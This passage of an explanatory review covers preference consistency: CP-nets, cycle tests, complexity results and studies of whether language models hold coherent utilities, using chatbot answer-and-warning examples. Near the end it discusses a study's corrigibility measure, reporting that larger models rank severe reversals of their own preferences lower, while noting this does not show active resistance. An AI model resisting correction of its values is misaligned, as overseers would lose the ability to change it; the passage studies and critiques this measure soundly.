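|---|---|---|
| Answer | none | full over partial |
| Warning | Answer | with a full answer: warning over no warning; with a partial answer: no warning over warning |

The tables define a second graph, whose nodes are whole outcomes. An edge connects any two outcomes that differ in exactly one feature (a "flip" of that feature), and it points from the better outcome to the worse according to that feature's table. If the network is consistent and a path of these edges leads from one outcome to another, the first is better than the second in every ranking that fits the network.

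The network is usually much smaller than the graph it induces. Ten two-valued features give 1,024 outcomes and 5,120 edges, but if no feature has more than two parents, the respondent fills in at most 40 rows.

### Networks without circular dependence

In *CP-nets*, a longer article that first appeared in 2004, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) prove that every acyclic CP-net is satisfiable. That is, some ranking of the outcomes fits all the tables if no chain of arrows leads from a feature back to itself and each row of the tables ranks the values strictly.

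The proof builds such a ranking one feature at a time. A network without circular dependence has at least one feature with no parents. Otherwise we could keep moving from a feature to one of its parents, and with finitely many features we would eventually return to one we had already visited. We choose a parentless feature and sort the outcomes into blocks by its value, with the best value on top. This feature is fixed within each block, so the remaining features form a smaller network that also has no circular dependence. We rank the outcomes in each block by the same method, until only one feature is left. The final ranking satisfies every table because outcomes that differ only in the chosen feature are in different blocks, with the better one higher, and outcomes that differ only in another feature are in the same block, where the smaller network's tables order them.

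In the small network, the full answers form the top block and the partial answers the bottom one. The result is:

1. full answer with a warning;
2. full answer without a warning;
3. partial answer without a warning;
4. partial answer with a warning.

In this example, the proof produces the only ranking that fits the tables, but in general several rankings fit. If we add honesty as a feature with no parents and no children, we could start the proof with honesty and rank every honest reply above every dishonest one. We could also start with length and rank every full answer above every partial one, which would put dishonest full answers above honest partial ones. Both rankings satisfy the tables, so neither is evidence of how the respondent would trade off honesty against length.

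### Parent features take priority

The ranking of the four replies contains a comparison that the respondent may not have intended. The second reply lacks a warning she wanted, and the third gives only a partial answer when she wanted a full one. The network ranks the second above the third, so violating her preference about answers counts as worse than violating her preference about warnings, although nobody asked her which matters more. Boutilier and colleagues call this consequence somewhat surprising and show that, in general, preferences about a parent have priority over preferences about its children.

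The priority comes from the words "all else equal". The preference for full answers applies whether or not there is a warning. The rule therefore ranks a full answer without a warning above a partial answer without one, even though leaving out the warning is right for the partial answer and wrong for the full one. A respondent who disagrees with this ranking doesn't prefer full answers all else equal. She prefers them only when they come with a warning, so her preferences about the answer and the warning each depend on the other, and she can no longer rely on the theorem.

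This priority does not settle every comparison. Suppose the respondent also wants the chatbot to cite a source if it gives a warning, and to cite none if it doesn't. The answer is then a parent of the warning, and the warning is a parent of the source. A full answer that omits the warning but cites a source goes against two of her preferences. A partial answer with neither a warning nor a source goes against only one, but it is her preference about the top feature. No path connects these two replies, so the network leaves them unranked.

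For some rules, the speaker wants parents to take priority. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) treats an obligation as a preference for keeping it over breaking it, all else equal. The paper is about duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. In its example, a town forbids dogs, but requires a fence around any house with a dog and forbids fences around other houses. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, separates perfect situations from imperfect ones. It can't express the duty to build a fence, because a house with a dog and a fence is still imperfect.

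A CP-net can represent these preferences if the dog is the parent of the fence, meaning that the preference about the fence depends on whether there is a dog. The best outcome is no dog and no fence, followed by a fence but no dog, then a dog and a fence, and finally a dog but no fence. A specification for AI agents could use the same structure for "stay within your scope, and if you exceed it, report it". An agent that exceeds its scope and reports this would rank above one that exceeds its scope without reporting it, but below any agent that stays within its scope.

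### Indifference can break the guarantee

The theorem assumes that each table ranks values strictly. If the respondent says instead that full and partial answers are equally good, all else equal, but keeps her preferences about warnings, the network still has no circular dependence, yet no ranking fits it:

- a full answer with a warning is better than a full answer without one;
- a full answer without a warning is as good as a partial answer without one;
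- a partial answer without a warning is better than a partial answer with one;
- a partial answer with a warning is as good as a full answer with one.

These statements form a strict cycle. Boutilier and colleagues use this pattern to show that indifference under "all else equal" is a strong claim. Indifference between the two lengths means that they are equally good with a warning and equally good without one, which is impossible if the warning improves one and worsens the other. Indifference doesn't create such a cycle if the preferences about the child features are the same for both tied values.

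This creates a problem for written rules about AI behaviour, which often contain permissions. Calegari and colleagues represent an explicit permission to do something or not as indifference, and a matter that no rule mentions as the absence of a ranking. Suppose a specification permits both full and partial answers, but requires a warning with full answers and forbids one with partial answers. These rules are easy to follow, but they fail the cycle check if the researcher records the permission as indifference. In such cases it is better to draw no edge for the permission. The graph then has only two edges, both about warnings, and passes.

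Calegari and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of missing comparison. If no rule mentions a feature, such as whether the tone is formal or casual, the graph splits into separate pieces, one for each tone. They call outcomes in different pieces strongly incomparable. Two outcomes in the same piece with no path between them are weakly incomparable, as in the trade-offs above. They think the weak kind is easier to fix, because the respondent already has views on every feature and only needs to say how they combine.

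### Circular dependence

When two features depend on each other, everything turns on the entries in the tables. Suppose a respondent makes four statements, all else equal:

- with a full answer, a warning is better than no warning;
- with a partial answer, no warning is better than a warning;
- with a warning, a partial answer is better than a full one;
- without a warning, a full answer is better than a partial one.

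Each statement adds an edge to the graph of replies, and the four edges form a loop, even though no two statements contradict each other and a person could give a reason for each. A full answer contains risky details, so it needs a warning, which would be clutter on a partial answer that leaves those details out. A warning suggests that the topic is dangerous, which favours a partial answer, while the absence of a warning suggests that the chatbot can safely say everything.

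| Better | Worse | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| full, warning | full, no warning | with a full answer, warn |
| full, no warning | partial, no warning | without a warning, answer in full |
| partial, no warning | partial, warning | with a partial answer, don't warn |
| partial, warning | full, warning | with a warning, answer in part |

If honesty is a third feature, the loop appears twice, once among the honest replies and once among the dishonest ones.

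A search for cycles of three would miss this loop. In the induced graph of a CP-net with two-valued features, each edge flips one feature, and a path can return to its start only if it flips each feature an even number of times. Every cycle therefore has an even length, so the graph never contains a cycle of three, however inconsistent the tables are.

Circular dependence can be consistent. If the respondent reverses her last two statements, she wants a warning with a full answer and no warning with a partial one. Both combinations are at the top, and the network doesn't rank them against each other. Boutilier and colleagues give this pattern as an example of a consistent network whose features depend on each other. It has the same arrows between features as the inconsistent network and differs only in its tables.

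A researcher can remove circular dependence by merging the two features into one with four values and asking the respondent to rank these directly. Boutilier and colleagues recommend this clustering, though it makes the tables larger. They found it hard to think of natural cyclic networks, since all the features in a cycle have to be equally important. Web pages were an exception, because the best way to display one part of a page can depend on how neighbouring parts appear, and vice versa.

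It may be more useful to look for a feature missing from the inconsistent statements. The respondent's reasons for the last two statements were about danger, and she used the warning only as a proxy for it. If danger is added as a feature, she can say that she prefers a partial answer on a dangerous topic and a full answer on a harmless one, and keep her two statements about warnings. Danger is then the parent of the answer, and the answer is the parent of the warning, so no feature depends on itself and a ranking exists.

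### Rules that extend answers

Each rule so far states a preference, such as honest over dishonest. Other rules only require the respondent to rank similar cases the same way. These rules add no edges until the respondent answers a question. They then copy each answer to other pairs of outcomes, and the copies can create cycles that the original answers didn't contain.

Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, illustrate this with a consumer who compares a pair of argyle socks and a bottle of wine, each delivered after some number of days. She prefers:

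- wine today to socks today;
- socks in one day to wine in two days;
- socks in two days to wine in one day.

No outcome appears in two of these answers, so they can't form a cycle. Now suppose that her preferences are also stationary, which means that her ranking of two deliveries doesn't change if both arrive the same number of days later. Her first answer then implies that she prefers wine to socks when both arrive in one day, and also when both arrive in two. She now prefers wine in one day to socks in one day, socks in one day to wine in two days, wine in two days to socks in two days, and socks in two days to wine in one day. This is a cycle, so no stationary ranking fits her answers.

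General rules about AI behaviour can have the same effect. Suppose a respondent prefers a dishonest full answer with a warning to an honest partial answer without one, and a dishonest partial answer without a warning to an honest full answer with one. These two preferences involve four different behaviours and are consistent with each other. If she also prefers honesty, all else equal, that rule connects them into a strict cycle. A failed check doesn't show whether she should give up the rule or one of the two preferences.

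For a rule with a direction, the researcher can add all its edges and run the ordinary check, which is exact because the rule amounts to a finite list of comparisons. For a rule that copies answers, Caradonna and Chambers prove that adding all the copies and looking for cycles is enough if the transformations behind the rule commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied doesn't matter. Delays commute, since adding one day and then two is the same as adding two days and then one.

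They also show that the check can fail when the order matters. Their second example uses endless sequences of prizes, with the rule that adding the same prize to the front of two sequences doesn't change their ranking. Write ax for the sequence x with prize a in front. The consumer prefers ax to by, bx to ay, cy to dx, and dy to cx. Even with every copy added, these answers contain no cycle. But if she ranks y at least as high as x, then ay is at least as good as ax, and by at least as good as bx, which completes a strict cycle: ax, by, bx, ay and back to ax. If she ranks x at least as high as y, the other two answers produce a cycle in the same way. Her answers are therefore compatible with the rule only if she leaves x and y unranked, without even calling them equal.

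A researcher using "all else equal" statements may assume that a respondent's preference about one feature never depends on the others, without knowing which way that preference goes. Economists call this assumption separability. The transformation behind it replaces whatever two behaviours have in common, and such replacements don't always commute, meaning that their order can change the result. Caradonna and Chambers therefore treat separability as one of the cases that need their more demanding general test.

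### The cost of checking

The component algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but a list of rules can be far shorter than the graph it describes. With 20 two-valued features, the induced graph of a CP-net has about a million outcomes and ten million edges, which an ordinary computer can handle. With 40 features, it has more than a trillion outcomes.

No fast method is likely to work for every network. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, which dates from 2008, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove that two basic problems are PSPACE-complete for general CP-nets. These are consistency (whether any ranking fits the network) and dominance (whether the network ranks one given outcome above another). PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete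 problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as any in NP, and all known methods for solving them take exponential time in the worst case.

The proofs use STRIPS planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Each action has preconditions, just as each flip in a CP-net depends on the values of the flipped variable's parents. Showing that one reply is better than another means finding a sequence of permitted flips between them, which can be very long even in a small network.

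Checking consistency remains easy if a network has no circular dependence and its tables are strict, because consistency then follows from the theorem. The best outcome is also easy to find by going through the features from parents to children and giving each its best value. Boutilier and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to the number of features, even if some are already fixed. A developer who only wants the best permitted behaviour may therefore never need to compare two arbitrary behaviours.

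*Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time*, a 2025 conference paper by Rauer, Basu and Honavar, gives a quick test for some networks with circular dependence. It uses CP-theories, which extend CP-nets with statements about relative importance, such as "honest rather than dishonest, whatever the length of the answer". For the chatbot's replies, that statement adds eight edges instead of four, because the two replies being compared no longer have to match in length. Nic Wilson had already found several conditions that guarantee consistency and allow some circular dependence, but checking them is hard (coNP-complete).

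The new test has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from one feature to another if the first appears as a condition in a statement about the second, or if a statement makes the first more important than the second.
2. Delete each arrow that comes only from conditions, if those conditions mention just one value of the first feature.
3. If the remaining arrows form no loop, the statements are consistent, provided that the statements about any single feature never conflict in the same circumstances.

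Step 2 is safe because a condition that mentions only one value leaves the preference in other cases unspecified. If someone says that a full answer is better than a partial one when there is a warning, and says nothing about answers without a warning, we can rank full answers higher in both cases. If they also say that a warning is better than none when the answer is partial, the two features depend on each other. But each condition mentions only one value, so the test deletes both arrows and the statements pass.

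The test can show that a set of statements is consistent, but not that it is inconsistent. In the inconsistent example with four statements, both values of each feature appear as conditions, so the loop between answer and warning remains and the test is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive for the consistent version, in which the respondent wants the features to match. But if she withdraws any one of the four inconsistent statements, one arrow disappears and the remaining three statements pass.

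For features with two values, all three steps take polynomial time. When statements pass the test, Rauer and colleagues can also compute an approximate ranking quickly. This ranking includes every comparison that follows from the statements and may include others, so a behaviour at the top of it has nothing above it in the original graph. They prove that statements which pass meet the loosest of Wilson's conditions, but not necessarily his stricter ones. They had not yet implemented the test, so how often it settles real cases is unknown.

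### From rules to a utility function

If the graph is small enough to build, the methods for ordinary lists of statements also work for rules. McGeachie describes four ways to number the outcomes. The first counts the outcomes reachable from each outcome, as in the proof of the consistency theorem. The second and third use the length of the longest path that starts at an outcome and the longest that ends at it, respectively. The fourth sorts the outcomes so that every strict edge points down the sequence. All four can take exponential time, since the graph has 2ⁿ nodes for n two-valued features.

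To avoid building the whole graph, McGeachie divides the features into groups that don't affect each other's preferences. He first assumes that every feature is independent and then looks for pairs of rules that contradict this. An umbrella is a burden on a sunny day and useful on a rainy one, so the umbrella and the weather belong in the same group. He then builds a small graph and a utility function for each group, and adds the functions together with positive weights. His main worked example has 16 rules about nine features, and he divides the features into five groups. The five graphs have 22 nodes in total, compared with 512 for the full graph.

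For the chatbot, honesty can form one group, with 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest. The answer and the warning must be scored together because, in the earlier CP-net, a warning improves a full answer but makes a partial one worse, and no sum of separate scores can represent this. The two replies she prefers are a full answer with a warning and a partial answer without one. Together they contain one full answer, one partial answer, one warning and one absence of a warning. The two replies she rejects contain the same features, so separate scores would give both pairs the same total, but her preferences require the preferred pair to score higher. Caradonna and Chambers turn this kind of argument into a general check for cycles, which tests whether any sum of separate scores could fit a respondent's answers.

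The four combinations of answer and warning score 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst in the network's ranking. A reply's utility is its honesty score times one weight plus its combination score times another. Any positive weights satisfy the rules so far. If both weights are 1, a dishonest full answer with a warning gets 3 and an honest partial answer with a warning gets 1. If the respondent adds that any honest reply is better than any dishonest one, the weight on honesty must be more than three times the other. Weights of 4 and 1 then give the eight replies the numbers 0 to 7.

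McGeachie finds suitable weights by writing each rule that spans several groups as a linear inequality and solving the inequalities together. Where the respondent has stated no such rule, choosing the weights settles a trade-off she left open, so the researcher has to ask her about it before treating the resulting order as hers.

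## The view that a model has one ranking plus noise

The cycle check treats every recorded answer as final, but language models often vary their answers. At ordinary settings, the same question can get "A" one time and "B" the next. Someone who thinks a model has a single ranking can therefore attribute an occasional contradiction to chance, just as the faster of two runners sometimes loses. Mazeika and colleagues argue for this view in detail in their study of 23 language models.

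### Fixed scores and random noise

Their method is a random utility model, a statistical model in which each outcome has a fixed score and each answer compares two scores after adding random noise to both. The respondent picks whichever total is higher. The version they use goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It draws the utility of each outcome o from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), independently of the other outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is then

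P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose the utility of a fall in global poverty has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the utility of receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the respondent chooses the fall in poverty about 84% of the time and the kayak about 16% of the time.

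Under this formula, the respondent chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean. If each question is asked a very large number of times, the majority answers therefore never form a cycle, but single answers can. The table covers three outcomes with evenly spaced means and gives the gap between neighbouring means in units of the square root in the formula. It assumes that the noise is independent for each answer and that all outcomes are equally noisy.

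| Gap between neighbours | Chance of choosing the better of two neighbours | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 84% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.05% |

With noise of this kind, every possible list of answers has some probability, so a cycle that would refute the ranking in the exact test only lowers the fit. A researcher finds the means and variances that make the observed answers most probable, then checks how well they predict answers left out of the fitting. If the respondent flipped a coin for each answer, the predictions would be right about half the time. The view can still be refuted, because a cycle that persists over many repetitions of the same three questions is evidence against any single ranking.

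Random noise also accounts for differences too small to notice. A random utility model gives a 100-word answer and a 101-word answer slightly different scores and predicts that each will be chosen about half the time. Near-indifference at each one-word step is then consistent with a clear preference between 100 words and 300.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a model to fit. When a language model answers with a single token (the unit of text it produces at each step), its choice has exactly the form of a random utility model called the conditional logit. The language model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit, and picks each token with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 1 and no other token is likely, the answer is "A" 73% of the time.

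This is weaker support for a single ranking than it seems, because it applies to each question separately. The logits are for the answer letters in that question, not for the outcomes. A language model could favour x over y by one logit in the first question, y over z by one in the second, and z over x by one in the third. Each answer would follow the rule, but no fixed scores for x, y and z could produce all three. The single-ranking view also requires each outcome to keep the same score whatever it is compared with and wherever it appears. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* itself warns that a model's preferences may depend on irrelevant features of the menu.

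In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of dependence in two Llama-3 models that compared three answers to the same prompt. They replaced one answer and recorded whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced answer came last, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller, compared with 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first. Fixed scores with fresh noise would also produce some reversals, but they don't explain why the reversal rate depended so much on the position of the replaced answer.

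### Design and results of the utility study

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models forced-choice questions about pairs of these outcomes. In most experiments they asked each question ten times in each presentation order, for twenty answers per pair. They used the default temperature of 1, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

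A program chose most of the pairs. It began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a first set of scores. It then asked about new pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted the scores again. Researchers learn little from asking about two outcomes with very different scores, because the answer is easy to predict, so this procedure predicted choices better than random selection did with the same number of questions.

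Larger models were more decisive, choosing the same outcome more reliably across repetitions and orders. Their preferences were also more transitive. The probability of a cycle in a randomly drawn triple fell sharply with scale, to below 1% for the largest models. The appendix that the paper cites for this sampling doesn't describe it. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices with steadily greater accuracy as scale increased.

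Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fit with seven newer models. Each fit used 136 to 168 outcomes from a single domain, with 5% of the pairs held out. The scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain.

Part of this success comes from easy questions. Accuracy was highest, at 98.6%, for outcomes in which between 1 and 1,000 followers of some religion survive. Many of these pairs differ greatly in the number of lives, and the models almost always preferred to save more people of the same religion. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for political policies, which have no such numbers. If the held-out pairs are typical, the ranking mispredicts about 725 of the 9,180 pairs of policies. This is still far better than chance, which supports the view that one ranking accounts for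 most of the answers.

### How small is a 1% cycle rate?

A rate below 1% is far lower than the 25% that random answers would give, but a single cycle is enough to fail the exact test. There are 20,708,500 triples of 500 outcomes. If a researcher asked about every pair and 1% of the triples were cyclic, the graph would contain about 207,000 cycles of three. At a rate of one in a million, it would still contain about 21.

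A simple calculation shows how much error a given cycle rate represents. Suppose a model has a strict ranking, and each answer goes against it with the same probability e, independently of the others. For a triple ranked x, y, z, a cycle appears in two cases:

- only the answer about x and z is wrong, with probability e(1 − e)²;
- only the answer about x and z is right, with probability e²(1 − e).

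These add up to e(1 − e), so a cycle rate of 1% means that about 1% of answers are wrong. The share may be higher in practice, because errors are more likely between close outcomes, where they cause fewer cycles. With a gap of 1 in the table, 11% of single answers go against the ranking, but only 4.1% of triples are cyclic.

### Cycles when models judge answers

Developers also use language models as judges to pick the better of two answers to a question. Reported cycle rates are higher for this task. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to compare long answers to the same question and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

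These figures don't show that models are less consistent about answers than about states of the world, because two answers to the same question are usually much closer in utility than a kayak and an asteroid, and closeness alone raises the cycle rate. In the table, reducing the gap from 1 to 0.5 with the same noise raises the rate from 4.1% to 15.6%, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a finding that intransitivity among judges is more common when the items are close in quality.

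The rates may also have different denominators. Jahan and colleagues exclude triples that they call "not testable", such as one in which B beats both A and C, because no answer about A and C could then complete a cycle. If their rates cover only triples whose first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, random answers would produce cycles half the time instead of a quarter, and 15.3% would be further below chance than a comparison with 25% suggests.

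Other studies count different violations. Tripathi and colleagues counted a violation whenever a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, including when it rated A and C as tied. They found this in 7.6% of samples for the larger Llama-3 model and 10.8% for the smaller. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts cases where a judge rates x equal to y and y equal to z, but not x equal to z. A judge that misses small differences would often do this without ever stating a cycle of strict preferences.

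A judge can produce few cycles on average and still produce many on particular documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports on four models that compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle of three, and so would fail the exact test. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples for one document (30.4%) were cyclic. The maximum possible is 20, and random answers would produce 14 on average, so the judge's answers about that document show little sign of a ranking.

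The treatment of noise and presentation order also differs. Jahan and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable answer, and took the majority of three runs. They tested order separately and found that swapping the two answers changed the judges' accuracy by at most two percentage points, although swaps could change many individual verdicts and leave accuracy almost the same. Order can strongly affect whether cycles appear. If a researcher presents three pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, a judge that always picks the first answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Averaging over both orders makes the same judge appear indifferent among all three, and the cycle disappears.

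### Averaging over presentation order

Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, and one objection is that this makes models look more consistent than they are. If a model tends to choose the first option whatever the outcomes are, averaging turns that habit into a fifty-fifty split, which the fitted scores represent as near equality. A model that answered "A" to every question would get the same score for all 500 outcomes. It would have no strict cycles, and a constant utility would represent its averaged answers perfectly.

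This extreme case doesn't describe the largest models, whose cycle rates fell while their answers became more decisive. The paper defends the remaining order effects by noting that such effects are well known in experiments with people, and that researchers commonly average over them. In the language models, they appear when a model has no firm preference, and the model then tends to favour one letter, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mazeika and colleagues take this pattern, GPT-4o's answers about the car, and the better fit after averaging as evidence that models have learned to give the same letter when they are indifferent.

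The defence shows that order effects are compatible with a single ranking, but a fixed bias towards one answer label explains the same evidence more simply. Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 logit and has a fixed bias of 4 logits towards "A". With x first, these add up to 5 logits, and the model chooses x 99.3% of the time. With y first, the bias outweighs the preference by 3 logits, and the model chooses x only 4.7% of the time. The average is 52%, although without the bias the model would choose x 73% of the time. Twenty answers are too few to distinguish 52% from an even split. If the preference for x were 8 logits instead, the model would almost always choose x in both orders, just as GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car.

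On this explanation, the model picks "A" whenever its bias toward that letter is stronger than its preference between the options, so the answer doesn't show which option it prefers. Averaging over the two orders improves the fit because the bias favours a different option in each order. The model may still have a real preference that doesn't show up in the averaged data. Reading the logits directly, instead of counting letters, would help to distinguish a weak preference from none.

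Some evidence also suggests that models rarely report ties even when they can. Tripathi and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style, and let them choose "tie". The models did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although they gave both answers the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases when scoring them one at a time. Judging answers is a different task from choosing between states of the world, but the result makes it harder to assume that models report ties by repeating a letter.

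Refusals cause a similar problem. When Zhou and Ackerman could not parse a reply, they counted it as half a vote for each option. A model that refused to compare lives by nationality would therefore appear to value them equally.

### From a good fit to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from these results that value systems have emerged in language models, but a good fit alone cannot establish this. If a program always chose the option with more letters, its answers would contain no strict cycles and fitted scores would predict them almost perfectly, yet nobody would say that the program values long descriptions. A language model could similarly order the 500 outcomes by how pleasant each description sounds.

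The paper also reports structure that a letter-counting program would lack. In larger models, the utility of a lottery is closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, even when the model has to infer the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios that start in one of two states and reach a good or bad ending with given probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting states better matched the endings they led to. This match disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work made a promotion less likely.

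They then used linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's score from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted scores. This shows that the models contain information about the scores, but not that they use it to choose, since a probe could also find the length of a sentence whether or not it affects the choice.

These results make a feature as crude as length an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models have learned how people usually rate events. People generally rate a likely promotion above an unlikely one, and a model that had learned this would do well in the 20 scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models become more alike with scale, and they suggest shared training data as a cause. They argue that utilities have more structure than a simple bias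 and can guide action. Tests of behaviour are needed to establish whether utilities do guide action, and Zhou and Ackerman warn against treating coherent choices as evidence of motives.

The difference matters for the paper's measure of corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept changes to its values. Mazeika and colleagues wrote new outcomes, each describing a future in which the model's preference between two of the original outcomes is reversed. The severity of a reversal is the gap between the utilities of those two outcomes. They added the reversals to the list of outcomes, refitted all the utilities, and calculated the correlation between the reversals' severities and their utilities. A low correlation means the model tends to rank severe reversals below mild ones, which they count as low corrigibility. The correlation fell as models grew larger. They note that this does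 not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

A model could score low on this measure without objecting to change as such. If it ranks a fall in global poverty far above an asteroid impact, reversing that preference would give an AI that prefers the asteroid impact. The reversal is severe, but people would also find that preference alarming in any AI, and a model that had learned how people rate such descriptions would rank it near the bottom. Reversals between outcomes with no moral importance, such as receiving $500,000 or $10, would be a better test, because the gap is large but preferring the $10 is merely odd.

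## The view that a model holds several rankings

Suppose a model has three rankings of the outcomes A, B and C, and uses each of them for a third of its answers:

- A over B over C;
- B over C over A;
- C over A over B.

Suppose a model holds the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and answers from each equally often. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the model makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. The majority answers form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive, and repeating the questions does not remove it. Repetition would average out random noise around a single ranking.

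This assumes that the model picks a ranking afresh for each question. If it answers each of the three questions once, its answers then form a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if coin flips decided them. If the model kept the same ranking for all three questions, its answers would never form a cycle.

### Cycles among people

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785, with a third of the voters holding each ranking. Liu and colleagues use it to illustrate why no reward model can represent a majority cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If a developer collects the same number of votes on each pair and fits the usual formula to them, all three scores are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although people divide two to one.

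Liu and colleagues estimated how common such cycles are with three responses by randomly drawing the share of the population that holds each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

A cycle doesn't always prevent a developer from finding a best response. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but small majorities of 51% to 53% prefer a fourth response to each of them. No reward model can match every majority preference among the four, but one can still score the fourth highest. Without such a winner, any response a system settles on would lose a majority vote to some other response. Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by training two language models to compete to produce the response people would prefer more often. With the three rankings above, its ideal solution is to give each response a third of the time.

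### A test for cycles that noise cannot explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model resembles a crowd of people who rank things differently. Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and developers then add feedback from many annotators. They claim only that models answer as if they drew on several rankings, and they propose no internal mechanism.

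The researchers gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars;
- which of two US cities has more people;
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

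Because a model's answers vary, the researchers needed a version of transitivity for probabilities. Suppose a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of the first two choices. If the model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it must choose x over z at least 50% of the time to meet the weak condition and at least 80% of the time to meet the strong one.

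*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that the weak condition always holds if each item has one fixed score and the noise is independent and equally distributed for all items. As Chawla and colleagues point out, the strong condition holds too. They measure violations of it in three steps:

1. Sort the items by their average share of wins, known as the Borda count.
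2. For each triple x, y, z in that order, find how far the share for x over z falls below the larger of the shares for x over y and y over z. If it doesn't fall below, record zero.
3. Average these shortfalls over all triples.

In the opening example, the shares are 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 1/3 for A over C, so the shortfall for that triple is 1/3.

A finite number of answers produces some shortfalls by chance. To estimate this effect, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each share of wins from the difference between two items' Borda counts. They assumed only that a larger difference never lowers the predicted share. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared their average shortfalls with that of the real answers.

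The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This held when the test was repeated within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so pooling those conditions cannot fully explain the difference. But the median excess over the eight combinations ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

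The paper concludes that a single ranking with equally distributed noise can't explain these violations, whatever form the noise takes. This doesn't rule out the fit Mazeika and colleagues used, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose x and y have mean utilities of 2 and 1 and a variance of 0.5 each, while z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 8.5. The respondent chooses x over y 84% of the time, y over z 63% and x over z 75%. One ranking produced all these answers, but they violate the strong condition because 75% is less than 84%.

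A cycle in the majority answers is better evidence, because no choice of means and variances could produce it. The paper gives one example, from GPT-OSS 20B. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. One example out of 19,600 triples doesn't show how common such cycles are.

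Another weakness of the test is that it uses Borda counts in place of the unknown scores. The paper's justification is an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. If they aren't, the simulations may overestimate or underestimate the shortfall that noise would cause.

### The mixture model

To test their own explanation, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model that gives each item i a score θᵢ. The probability of choosing i over j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), as for the logits of two answer letters. Their mixture has several lists of scores, called components, and generates each answer as follows:

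1. Pick component k with probability πₖ.
2. With probability αₖ, ignore the scores and toss a fair coin. This step represents cases in which a model refuses to compare the items and picks at random.
3. Otherwise, answer from the scores in component k.

The overall probability of choosing i over j is therefore

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

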